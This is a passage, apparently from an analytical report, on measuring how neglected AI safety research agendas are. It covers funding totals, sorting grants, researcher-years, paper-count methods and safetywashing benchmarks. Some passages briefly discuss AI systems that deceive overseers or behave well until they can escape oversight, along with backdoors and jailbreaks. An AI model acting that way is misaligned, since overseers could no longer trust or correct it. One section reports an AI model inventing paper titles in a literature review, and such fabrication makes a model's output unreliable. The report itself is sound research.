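| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32M | about $138M |
| Total | about $566M | about $1,850M |

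On these figures, giving will more than triple in a year, though several of the 2026 numbers are guesses. The $200 million for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, comes from hiring material that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it hadn't published a list of those grants.

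Two published totals for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, differ for 2025. Manifund got $409 million by adding up two funds in Coefficient Giving's public database. Coefficient Giving's post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving expects the figure to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The two 2025 totals cover different sets of grants, so comparing one year's figure from the database with another year's from the post isn't a reliable way to measure growth.

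Adding up the rows also counts regranted money twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own, and both have a row. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round, and that money is also in two rows. Manifund doesn't think the overlap changes the overall picture, and a rough upper limit of $97 million, or about 5% of the 2026 total, supports this. That limit assumes that everything given out by Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor came from other funders in the table, and that Coefficient's total includes the $29 million that its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, gave through SFF. But a single regrant of $2 million could double the apparent spending on a small agenda.

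Some of the growth comes from multi-year grants. In 2026, Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is about $35 million and $23 million a year. To estimate annual spending, an assessor should divide each grant by the number of years it covers, which usually makes growth in a boom year look smaller.

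### Why the total doesn't settle which agenda is short

The field could receive another billion dollars without any of it reaching agent foundations. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024. In *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the AI news site Transformer, which Coefficient also funded, counted only about $12 million of that year's grants, or about 7% of the $168 million, as technical alignment and oversight projects. A broader definition of alignment would raise the share, but a funder who saw only the total could easily have thought that alignment research was well funded.

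Large grants make funding totals even less informative. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads. The agendas Resolution pursues will look generously funded, but other agendas will have no more money than before.

Arb Research's 2025 map of the field lists funders for many agendas, but its reviewers don't collate public funding figures, so an assessor has to start from individual grants.

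### Sorting grants by agenda

Manifund's *Trace* is a convenient starting point. It combines grant records from more than 20 sources, and by November 2026 it covered over 4,900 grants totaling $3.5 billion. AI assigns most of the topic tags, and Manifund warns that these may be wrong. The tags also identify broad cause areas rather than research agendas, so the assessor still has to read the grant descriptions.

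*Trace* also includes lump-sum estimates for funders that don't report their grants. For example, it estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million, but itemises only 9% of it. The rest belongs in a separate "unassigned" row. Spreading it across agendas in proportion to the known grants would assume that undisclosed grants are split among topics the same way as disclosed ones, which nobody outside the fund can check.

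Published funding totals for recent years are too low because funders publish grants late. In October 2026, Coefficient's two funds had listed about $287 million in grants for the year, less than a third of what Coefficient expected to commit, and had not listed the Resolution grant. Sorting the 2025 grants is safer.

The next step is to record each grant once, under the organisation that does the research. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its projects were funded by a programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Both are also part of a larger scheme led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), so a database that imported both funders' lists would count them twice. Recipients' announcements cause the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* adds up commitments from five principal supporters, at least three of which also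 appear in Manifund's figures.

Many grants support a whole organisation, so the assessor needs a rule for splitting them between cause areas. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) uses the websites of 89 organisations that SFF had recommended for funding to place each in one or two areas. The minimum for an area counts only organisations that clearly do mainly that work, and the maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that does some of it. For AI, the minimum was $28.2 million and the maximum $30.6 million, and the best guess was their average, $29.4 million.

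Averaging the minimum and maximum funding each area could have received works if no organisation is in more than two areas. Each area gets half of a shared grant, and the halves add up to the original amount. But FAR.AI planned to spend its $30 million on four areas. If each could have received anywhere from nothing to the full $30 million, the average is $15 million per area, or $60 million in total, which is twice the actual amount. When a grant covers more than two areas, dividing it equally avoids this double counting, and dividing it in proportion to the number of staff in each area is better still. The minimum and maximum are still worth reporting, because they may be very far apart for a small agenda.

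### Government and company money

Most lists of charitable funders leave out government programmes, so the assessor has to add them. UK AISI's *Grants* describes two. One is a Challenge Fund that awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and the other is a scheme for risks to society and infrastructure that has 20 projects under way. In the United States, AI Forge, run by two federal science agencies, offers universities about $1.5 million a year per award for interpretability, control and related work. Manifund mentions AI Forge but leaves it out of its table.

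Computing power should have its own column because it is a great help to researchers who train models but almost no help to philosophers of agency. According to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), Amazon's cloud business offered £5 million in credits alongside one UK grant programme. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised UK researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

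Company spending is largely unknown. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's investment in safety research as heavy but gives no amount. The disclosed amounts are small. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to outside researchers in the same piece, and *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 projects that share a little over $5 million.

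Headcounts allow a rough guess at company spending. McAleese counted 85 safety researchers at three large companies, and Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four. If each person cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power, the companies would spend between $85 million and $373 million a year. The high figure is about two thirds of the total in Manifund's table for 2025. These estimates are too uncertain to add to the total for any agenda, but several companies have interpretability teams, so counting only grants would make interpretability look more neglected than it is.

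### Two sets of grants, sorted

UK AISI's Alignment Project is one of the few large programmes that fund only alignment and control. It chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, with £27 million in total support from governments, companies and charities, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages £450,000 per project. UK AISI publishes the full list of awardees, but its *Our priority research areas* groups research questions by academic discipline, not by alignment problem, so that an economist or a learning theorist can find the relevant ones. An assessor therefore has to sort the projects by what each one studies.

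Seven of the awards serve as examples. UK AISI describes the first three, and the winners' institutions describe the other four in their announcements: ELLIS Institute (2026), Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

| Project | What it studies | Running example it might count towards |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses in readable language | Interpretability, if defined broadly |
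| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Incentives, information and rules around deployed AI | Multi-agent safety, if defined broadly |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Making the results of training more predictable | None |
| ELLIS Institute | Models that can tell when someone is testing them | Interpretability, in part |
| Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training produces misaligned systems | Agent foundations, if defined broadly |
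| Duchi and colleagues | The data an AI system needs to learn honest preferences | None |
| Smolin and Dworczak | The design of interactions between people and AI | Multi-agent safety, if defined broadly |

Under narrow definitions, none of the seven projects clearly belongs to any of the running examples. Under broad ones, two count towards interpretability, two towards multi-agent safety and one towards agent foundations. At the average award, that would be about £900,000 each for interpretability and multi-agent safety, and £450,000 for agent foundations. These estimates are weak because seven projects that someone chose to publicise aren't a fair sample of 60, and because awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so one large award could outweigh several small ones.

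According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the programme's organisers also chose its topics partly to focus on areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. Anyone relying on an older claim that one of these areas is neglected should check whether the programme has since funded it.

The second set is easier to sort. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academic research, lists 27 projects on understanding safety in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. According to Manifund, they share a little over $10 million, an average of about $370,000. Going by their titles, five are explicitly about multi-agent systems, and a sixth is about harms from interactions between AI agents. Only one title mentions interpretability, though two more refer to mechanisms inside models or minds. None is obviously about agent foundations. If each project received the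 average award, multi-agent safety got $1.9 million to $2.2 million and interpretability got $0.4 million to $1.1 million, depending on whether the less explicit titles are counted.

Ranking the two agendas by headcount gives the reverse order, with interpretability far ahead. Both rankings can be right, since Schmidt Sciences is a small part of the field and can easily favour a topic that others don't. An assessor who looked only at its grants would get the comparison wrong.

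### From a grant to researcher-years

To compare a grant with a headcount, the assessor has to estimate how many years of research it pays for:

researcher-years = grant ÷ (salary × (1 + overhead rate) + computing cost per researcher)

The first two rows below use invented costs for a $3 million grant, with overhead (payroll taxes, office space and administration) at 40% of salary.

| Type of work | Salary | Overhead | Computing | Cost per researcher-year | Researcher-years from $3M |
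|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | $150,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $220,000 | 13.6 |
| Experiments on large models | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 | 6 |
| University group (from a real award) | – | – | – | at most $134,000 | at least 22 |

The last row comes from the ELLIS Institute's award, which supports five full-time researchers for two years, or ten researcher-years. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, no award exceeded £1 million, so a researcher-year costs the programme at most £100,000, or about $134,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. University research can cost this little partly because many of the researchers are students or postdocs, and the host may pay some of the overhead. UK AISI can provide computing credits separately.

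$3 million buys anything from 6 to more than 22 years of work, depending on the cost per researcher. If all £27 million went to researchers at the ELLIS price, it would pay for about 270 researcher-years, or 135 people for two years. That is more than a fifth of the 604 FTE on McAleese's technical list, and many of the people funded are academics whom the list doesn't include. At $500,000 per researcher per year, the same money would pay for 36 people for two years.

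How neglected a problem looks also depends on whether you count dollars or people. Ten theorists at $220,000 each cost $2.2 million a year, and ten experimentalists at $500,000 each cost $5 million. The two agendas are equally neglected by headcount, but by spending, the theoretical one scores about 0.7 points higher on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale. A funder should count dollars and someone deciding where to work should count people, but neither should mix the two in one calculation.

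Small agendas can change quickly when a funder takes an interest. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three partners offered up to $10 million for multi-agent safety. At $500,000 per person per year, $10 million would pay for ten people for two years, nearly doubling the 11 FTE that McAleese found at dedicated organisations. The deadline passed in August, and by November Schmidt Sciences had not announced any winners.

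### Little money and room for more

An agenda that receives little money may still be unable to use more. It has room for more funding if additional money would pay for good work that wouldn't otherwise happen. If an agenda lacks qualified researchers, experienced people to supervise them, or computing power that nobody will sell it, a larger grant may only raise salaries or go unspent.

The best evidence of room for more funding is proposals that reviewers have approved but nobody has funded. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals, and OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for about 12 projects that reviewers had already vetted, based on the average award. In a smaller round on the site grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but there was money for only 33, at about $30,000 each. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing, and funding them at the same rate would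 have cost about $1.8 million. The other rejections are much weaker evidence, because many of those proposals may have been poor.

Some people argue that research across the field as a whole can't absorb billions of dollars. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the field as of September 2025, including non-technical staff. Even if there are now 1,500, the money expected for 2026 comes to more than $1.2 million per person. People who make this argument doubt that so few researchers can use so much money well, and they would spend much of it on political campaigns and media, where existing industries could absorb it.

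One reply is that funders can usefully spend more on each researcher. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to ask for larger computing budgets and salaries that compete with those at AI companies. Another is that money can bring in people from outside the field. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Others blame the way funders give money away. Coefficient says its own staff's time is the main limit on doing more, and prizes for results would need fewer staff to judge proposals in advance.

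These replies show that funders can commit very large sums, but not that the money will buy good research. In 2025 Irving called alignment one of the most "under‑resourced challenges of our time", but it will take some years to see what Resolution does with $160 million. The critics are at least partly right about talent. Coefficient reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and the field's leaders named talent as the main constraint in a 2026 survey.

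A funder with $1 million for one agenda has little need to know whether the field can absorb a billion dollars. That funder can ask each group what it would do with 50% more money, whom it would hire, and who would supervise the new staff. Where supervision is lacking, some programmes supply part of it. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists mentoring from UK AISI's scientists alongside the Alignment Project's grants. This mentoring helps newcomers whose own departments have nobody working on alignment.

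If four of the eight people on McAleese's list for agent foundations could each supervise two newcomers, there would be room for eight more people, who would cost about $1.8 million a year at the theory rate above. To spend $20 million a year, a funder would first have to persuade established mathematicians or philosophers to change fields.

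## Counting the papers

Lists of organisations and grants leave out many of the people who write about AI safety. In 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classified every accepted paper since 2019 from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and found 2,328 on safety. Of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but even with those included, more than four fifths of the papers would have none.

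Bibliometrics, the measurement of research by counting and classifying publications and citations, can include these people. But the results depend heavily on where assessors look and what they count as safety. Published totals for roughly the same six years range from about 2,000 safety papers to about 56,000.

### The steps of a paper count

An assessor first chooses a body of papers to search (the corpus) and retrieves the ones that might be about safety. The assessor then sorts those by topic, checks a sample by hand, and adjusts for the growth of AI research as a whole.

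Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, followed these steps to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found that none of the safety papers named these communities. An AI model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It was instructed to keep doubtful cases as safety or ethics. This produced 3,172 possible safety papers. A second pass with a longer prompt removed those where safety was a side issue and sorted the remaining 2,182 into 19 topics.

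To check the labels, Silva ran a different model on samples of the papers, and one of the study's authors judged every case where the two models disagreed. The author agreed with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. This check can't catch papers to which both models gave the same wrong label, which is a particular risk for small topics that neither model recognises well.

Adjusting for growth matters because conferences accept far more papers than they used to. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted about 2,445 papers at five large conferences in 2017 and nearly 19,800 in 2025, an increase of about 30% a year. A topic with 10 papers in 2017 would have needed 81 in 2025 to keep its share.

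The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. In Silva's data, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and Silva says it "almost disappeared". But there were only 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the shares correspond to 6 papers and about 8. The number of papers on agent foundations rose slightly, while other safety topics grew enormously. All accepted papers at the ten conferences increased 2.9 times over the same period, so relative to AI research as a whole, agent foundations shrank by about half:

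(8 ÷ 6) ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.46

With only six papers at the start, one more or one fewer would change this result noticeably. To judge neglectedness, the assessor should still use the plain count of about 8 papers a year. The adjusted figure helps show whether interest in a topic is really growing.

### Ways of finding the papers

Early counts relied on people reading the papers. In 2020, Riedel and Deibel published the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI that would change society on a very large scale). They tried to include everything 17 organisations had produced since 2016, about 360 items, and added about 570 others less systematically. A paper qualified only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, so someone had to judge each one.

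Clustering groups papers without fixing the topics in advance. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research from several platforms and used software to cluster it. Their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, suggests that funders compare such clusters with experts' maps of the field, because a mismatch may point to a neglected area. Clustering could reveal a topic nobody had thought to list, but only if the collection includes papers on it.

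Both projects found a fall in output that may not have been real. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 but only 50 in 2020, and couldn't explain the drop. When they included blog posts, the count rose over the same period, from 125 to 161. Kirchner and colleagues saw a decline on the preprint site arXiv. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* reports that this decline was spurious and that they corrected the dataset. A funder who took either fall at face value would have thought the field was becoming more neglected.

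A systematic review combines a documented search with close reading. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for AI terms together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from influential work, and kept 383. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out forum posts and most preprints, so the review covers little recent alignment work.

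Keyword searches can cover many more papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 conference papers, of which 11,831 matched at least one safety or ethics keyword. They then used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts of the matches, and discarded nearly half. The choice of keywords can favour some topics over others. The safety list they print includes "mechanistic interpretability" but neither "multi-agent" nor "decision theory", so the search found papers on those two subjects only if they matched another term.

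Another approach is to train a classifier on examples. Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research on new technologies, labelled 2,806 articles as safety research or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, they used these examples to develop a model that applies the same labels to AI articles in a collection of more than 280 million scholarly works. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output had grown by 312% but was still about 2% of AI research. ETO's *AI safety*, which uses newer data, lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and gives this as 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

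For Arb Research's 2025 map of the field, the reviewers gathered more than 3,000 links: papers whose title or abstract mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", everything by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two forums. An AI model filtered and sorted the links first, but it systematically left out relevant work, so the reviewers went through them again by hand and kept 700 to 800.

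| Source | Method | Searched | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Hand-built list | No fixed corpus | About 930 items |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Database search, then reading | 2,783 candidates | 383 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, then an AI filter | 102,329 papers | 6,442, including ethics |
| ETO | Trained classifier | AI articles in English | About 56,000 |
| Arb Research | Keywords, author lists and forums, then a manual pass | Over 3,000 links | 700–800 |
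| Silva | AI models read every abstract | 69,290 papers | 2,182 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | An AI model read every abstract | 55,794 papers | 2,328 |

ETO's total is about 25 times Silva's, partly because ETO searched far more places and defines safety much more broadly. ETO includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias in any AI system, while Silva counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable ones. Silva compared labels with Roytburg and Miller, who also used a broad definition. Of 1,882 papers they had labeled as safety, Silva's method gave only 27% the same label.

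A broad definition can still exclude a particular line of research. ETO's definition rules out research agendas, and under it, articles that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for later research are less likely to qualify. Much of agent foundations consists of such work.

### Precision, recall and small topics

Precision and recall measure how well a search or classifier works. Precision is the share of the papers it keeps that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant papers that it keeps. ETO's classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Near-perfect scores are unrealistic on this task, since human coders who labelled the same 256 articles agreed on only 75% of them.

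Low recall is a serious problem when it affects one topic more than others. Suppose there are 800 papers on interpretability and 80 on multi-agent safety, and a classifier finds nearly all of the interpretability papers but misses half of those on multi-agent safety.

| | Interpretability | Multi-agent safety | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that exist | 800 | 80 | 880 |
| Papers the classifier finds | 720 | 40 | 760 |
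| Recall | 90% | 50% | 86% |

Interpretability has 10 times as many papers as the smaller topic, but the count gives 18 times as many. The overall recall of 86% doesn't reveal this error because it mostly reflects recall for interpretability, the larger topic.

An assessor who knows a topic's precision and recall can correct its count:

estimated number of papers = papers kept × precision ÷ recall

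If the classifier also puts 10 unrelated papers under multi-agent safety, it keeps 50 papers with a precision of 80%. The estimate is then 50 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 80, which is the true figure.

Recall is hard to measure for a small topic. The assessor needs a list of relevant papers from another source, such as researchers' publication pages, to see how many the classifier found. If the list has 10 papers and the classifier found 5, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Given the 40 correctly labelled papers, the topic might then have anywhere from about 50 to 170 papers in total.

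The list of known papers should also be independent of the search. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords caught 68 of 75 known safety papers, a recall of 91%. But those papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so recall on other papers is probably lower. Their later check of 120 decisions by the AI filter doesn't help estimate that recall, because it covered only papers that the keywords had already found.

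Precision can also be misleading, because it depends on how common the topic is. A classifier might find 80% of safety papers and wrongly keep 1% of the others. Its precision would be 99% on a test set where half the papers are about safety, but 62% in a corpus where 2% are. ETO took some of its labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so its precision across all AI research could be lower than 73%.

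### Counts for the three running examples

Arb Research lists the year's outputs, mostly papers and blog posts, under each agenda. Sparse coding, an attempt to break a model's internal signals into separate, understandable concepts, has 44 outputs, the most in interpretability. Reverse engineering has 33. The two agendas on aligning multiple AIs have 12 each, and agent foundations has 10.

| Running example | Arb Research, one year to November 2025 | Silva, 2020–2025 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 2019–2026 |
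|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 across 14 agendas | 761 | 657 |
| Multi-agent safety | 24 across 2 agendas, or 62 across 6 | 19 | 45 |
| Agent foundations | 10, or 30 with three related agendas | 37 | 27 |

Interpretability is far ahead in every column. It has 15 to 40 times as many conference papers as multi-agent safety, but only 3 to 8 times as many outputs in Arb Research's list. One likely reason is that the reviewers wanted to show what each agenda had produced, so they listed several outputs for even small agendas but only a selection for large ones. The list is useful for finding examples of work, but it understates the gap between large and small agendas.

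The conference studies disagree about which of the other two agendas is smaller. Silva has about twice as many papers on agent foundations as on multi-agent safety, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has the reverse. Growth in multi-agent safety may explain part of this, because Silva stops at 2025 and 999 of the other study's 2,328 papers are from 2026. The models may also have sorted similar papers differently. The two studies have at most 128 papers on these topics between them, so an assessor with access to both sets of labels could read every abstract in a day or two. Until someone does, neither count is a good reason to prefer one agenda over the other.

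### Theory, forum posts and unpublished work

Conference papers are a particularly poor measure of some agendas. Arb Research lists 22 outputs on AI control in one year, while Silva found 2 control papers in six years and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 9 in about seven and a half. Much of the work on control appears as preprints, reports and blog posts, so an assessor who counted only conference papers would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone worked on it.

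A count of papers can also miss theoretical work posted on forums. About half the respondents to a 2022 survey of alignment researchers called the Alignment Forum their main place to share research, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*. Adding forum posts to the count would help, but then the assessor has to decide how many posts equal a paper, and Riedel and Deibel point out that a typical post is a smaller piece of research. Papers in different fields also represent different amounts of work. Two mathematicians might spend three years on one proof while an interpretability team publishes several papers a year by trying a method on new models. A count of papers would then make the mathematicians' agenda look more neglected than a count of researcher-years would.

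Companies publish only part of what they do. Arb Research lists 18 outputs for iterative alignment and 24 for the two agendas on aligning multiple AIs. Counting papers makes iterative alignment look more neglected, but by Arb Research's own guesses, at least 20 times as many people work on it. Even published company work is easy to miss, as a commenter on *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* found when looking for Google DeepMind's interpretability papers.

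Paper counts therefore work best for comparing agendas whose researchers mostly publish at the same conferences. For agent foundations or work inside companies, even a rough headcount is usually better.

### Invented titles in a machine-assisted count

Most of the recent counts rely on AI models, which can add errors as well as miss papers. Arb Research's 2025 review has an entry called "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach", about finding overlooked alignment ideas and testing them. The entry listed AE Studio's three outputs under invented titles that sounded plausible and captured themes of the company's work. A commenter from AE Studio reported these titles and also pointed out that a critique listed in the entry, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", didn't seem to exist. Its web address contained "example-critique".

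The commenter thought a language model had made up the titles and that nobody had noticed during review. The reviewers used AI for limited tasks, including extracting details from links and final formatting, and say they watched the results closely. They also asked 10 friends to review the draft and 50 safety researchers to look over the parts they knew best.

The count of three outputs was still right because the links led to real work. But anyone who classified the review's entries by title would have classified papers that don't exist, and a count of critiques would have included a nonexistent one.

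A small random check would probably not have caught this. With four invented titles among roughly 800 links, a reader who opened 50 links at random would have had only about a 22% chance of finding even one. For a large agenda such as interpretability, a few errors like these hardly change the count, so checking a sample is enough. For an agenda with 10 or 20 outputs, the assessor should open every link and compare the title with the page.

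## Deciding whether research without a safety label counts

Paper counts differ so much partly because assessors disagree about whether to include research that its authors don't call safety. Robustness researchers try to keep models working when inputs are noisy or an attacker has tampered with them. Calibration researchers try to make a model's confidence match how often it is right. Preference learning trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. It is part of the work of company post-training teams, which may have more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff. Many academics also study the insides of neural networks for scientific reasons.

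Suppose 20 researchers are dedicated to a problem, and 400 people in a related field are producing results that might help. An assessor who counts only the 20 will find that the problem looks neglected, but is assuming that none of the other work is useful. Counting all 400 in full makes the problem look 21 times as crowded.

### The case for counting it

A proof or a training method works equally well whatever its author intended. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay by a PhD student, lists nine pieces of academic work that bear on alignment. They include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail.

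The essay also tries to work out how much such research adds up to. It starts with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplies it by the share of their work that is relevant:

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *C* is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and *S* is the share aimed at making present systems safe. *CS* is the fraction of capability research that also helps with present safety, and *SL* is the fraction of present safety research that also helps with long-term alignment. With invented values of 90%, 5%, 5% and 10% respectively, the relevant share is 0.95%, or about 855 of 90,000 people. The essay then assumes this work is 80% less effective than dedicated work, which leaves the equivalent of 171 dedicated researchers. A 2019 roundup of dedicated safety research covered about 110.

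The essay concluded, with little confidence in the exact numbers, that academia probably contributed about as much as the dedicated community did. Academia is so large that even a tiny relevant share of it is a lot of people.

### The dispute over duplicated interpretability research

If safety researchers repeat work that academics have already published, the academic work must have been relevant. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher who posts as scasper, argued that this had happened several times. For example, safety researchers wrote about "superposition" and "polysemanticity", which describe how a network packs several unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Other researchers had studied much the same thing since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement". Casper had also co-written a survey of 21 interpretability topics, and safety researchers had done a significant part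 of the work on only four.

Some readers thought Casper overstated the case. One doubted his suggestion that reverse engineering a network is just a version of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. Another defended reinvention because a new description of an old problem can lead to new ideas. Casper agreed that it can, but thought that in the case of superposition, the new terms had mainly confused newcomers and isolated the two groups.

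*Mechanistic?*, a history by two academics (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), supports much of Casper's account. They report that researchers in natural language processing were analysing the insides of language models by 2016. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, where the approach was new. When Olah's colleagues and followers moved to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had similar goals and methods. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums and in chat groups that many academics didn't know about. One popular guide credited activation patching, a way to test which parts of a model cause an output, to a 2022 paper, although two papers had used it in 2020.

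The two groups have since moved closer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several safety non-profits. In the same year, Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers, for which Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*.

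This history affects a headcount in two ways. If half of what one group of 50 finds repeats what another group of 50 has already published, the two together make about as much progress as 75 people, so counting all 100 overstates the effort. Labels also change while the work stays the same. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe academics who took up the word "mechanistic" as students and funders became interested in it. Anyone counting researchers by that word would have recorded these academics as new.

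### The case against counting it

Several commenters on the 2020 essay agreed that some academic work helps, but thought an 80% discount was too small. One guessed that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the valuable work. If that were true in the invented example, the 855 academics would have done the other 30%, which is as much as 47 dedicated researchers would do. Each academic would count for about 0.055 of a dedicated researcher, a discount of about 94%.

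The commenter reasoned that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people with other goals seldom solve its core problems. Suppose a team halves a model's error rate on blurred photographs. This improves average performance, but the dangerous case may be a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape oversight, and such a system could do very well on the team's test.

Another objection is that ordinary machine-learning research may speed up capabilities more than it helps with safety. That is a good reason for a funder not to pay for more of it, but any help it gives with alignment still makes the problem less neglected. The assessor should include that help in the count of effort, and include the harm from faster capabilities progress in the estimate of what further funding would do.

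Relevance also varies a lot within a field. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* thought that at least 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to show how models work, because most of it aimed to increase users' trust. Using one weight for the whole field would overstate the relevance of most of these papers and understate the relevance of the rest.

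### Testing whether the work transfers

The assessor can take a sample of unlabelled papers and check whether the research addresses the same failure as the target problem, whether it makes the same assumptions about the system, and whether a solution would carry over. The table gives plausible answers for one target problem, detecting a capable model that deceives its overseers.

| Unlabelled research | Same failure? | Same assumptions? | Would a solution carry over? |
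|---|---|---|---|
| Making image classifiers cope with noise | No, the errors are accidental | No, the classifier isn't trying to pass a test | Hardly at all |
| Calibration | Partly, since both concern misleading answers | No, it assumes that the model isn't hiding what it knows | Only if something else ensures honesty |
| Finding backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker planted in a model) | Partly | Partly, since a deceptive model may have no fixed trigger | Sometimes |
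| Reading concepts from a language model's internal signals | Often | Mostly, if the models are similar | Often, after tests on deceptive models |

People can reasonably disagree about these answers. Casper considers deception and backdoors almost the same technical problem, but one of his readers replied that deception is much harder to define and may not change a model's behavior much. An assessor who agrees with Casper would give backdoor research a high weight.

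If research without a safety label counts, it should count only towards the part of the problem it addresses. A safe system may need both robustness and good goals, in which case a thousand people working on robustness wouldn't make up for having nobody working on goals.

### Testing whether the measure follows capability

The three questions are about the subject of the research. Another test is whether scores on its benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a wide range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

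Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge. They gave more weight to benchmarks that separated the models better. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

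| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% (with accuracy) |
| Calibration | Root mean squared calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Supervision of systems that outperform people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Robustness to confusing text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
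| Agreement with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) | GCG | −28.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

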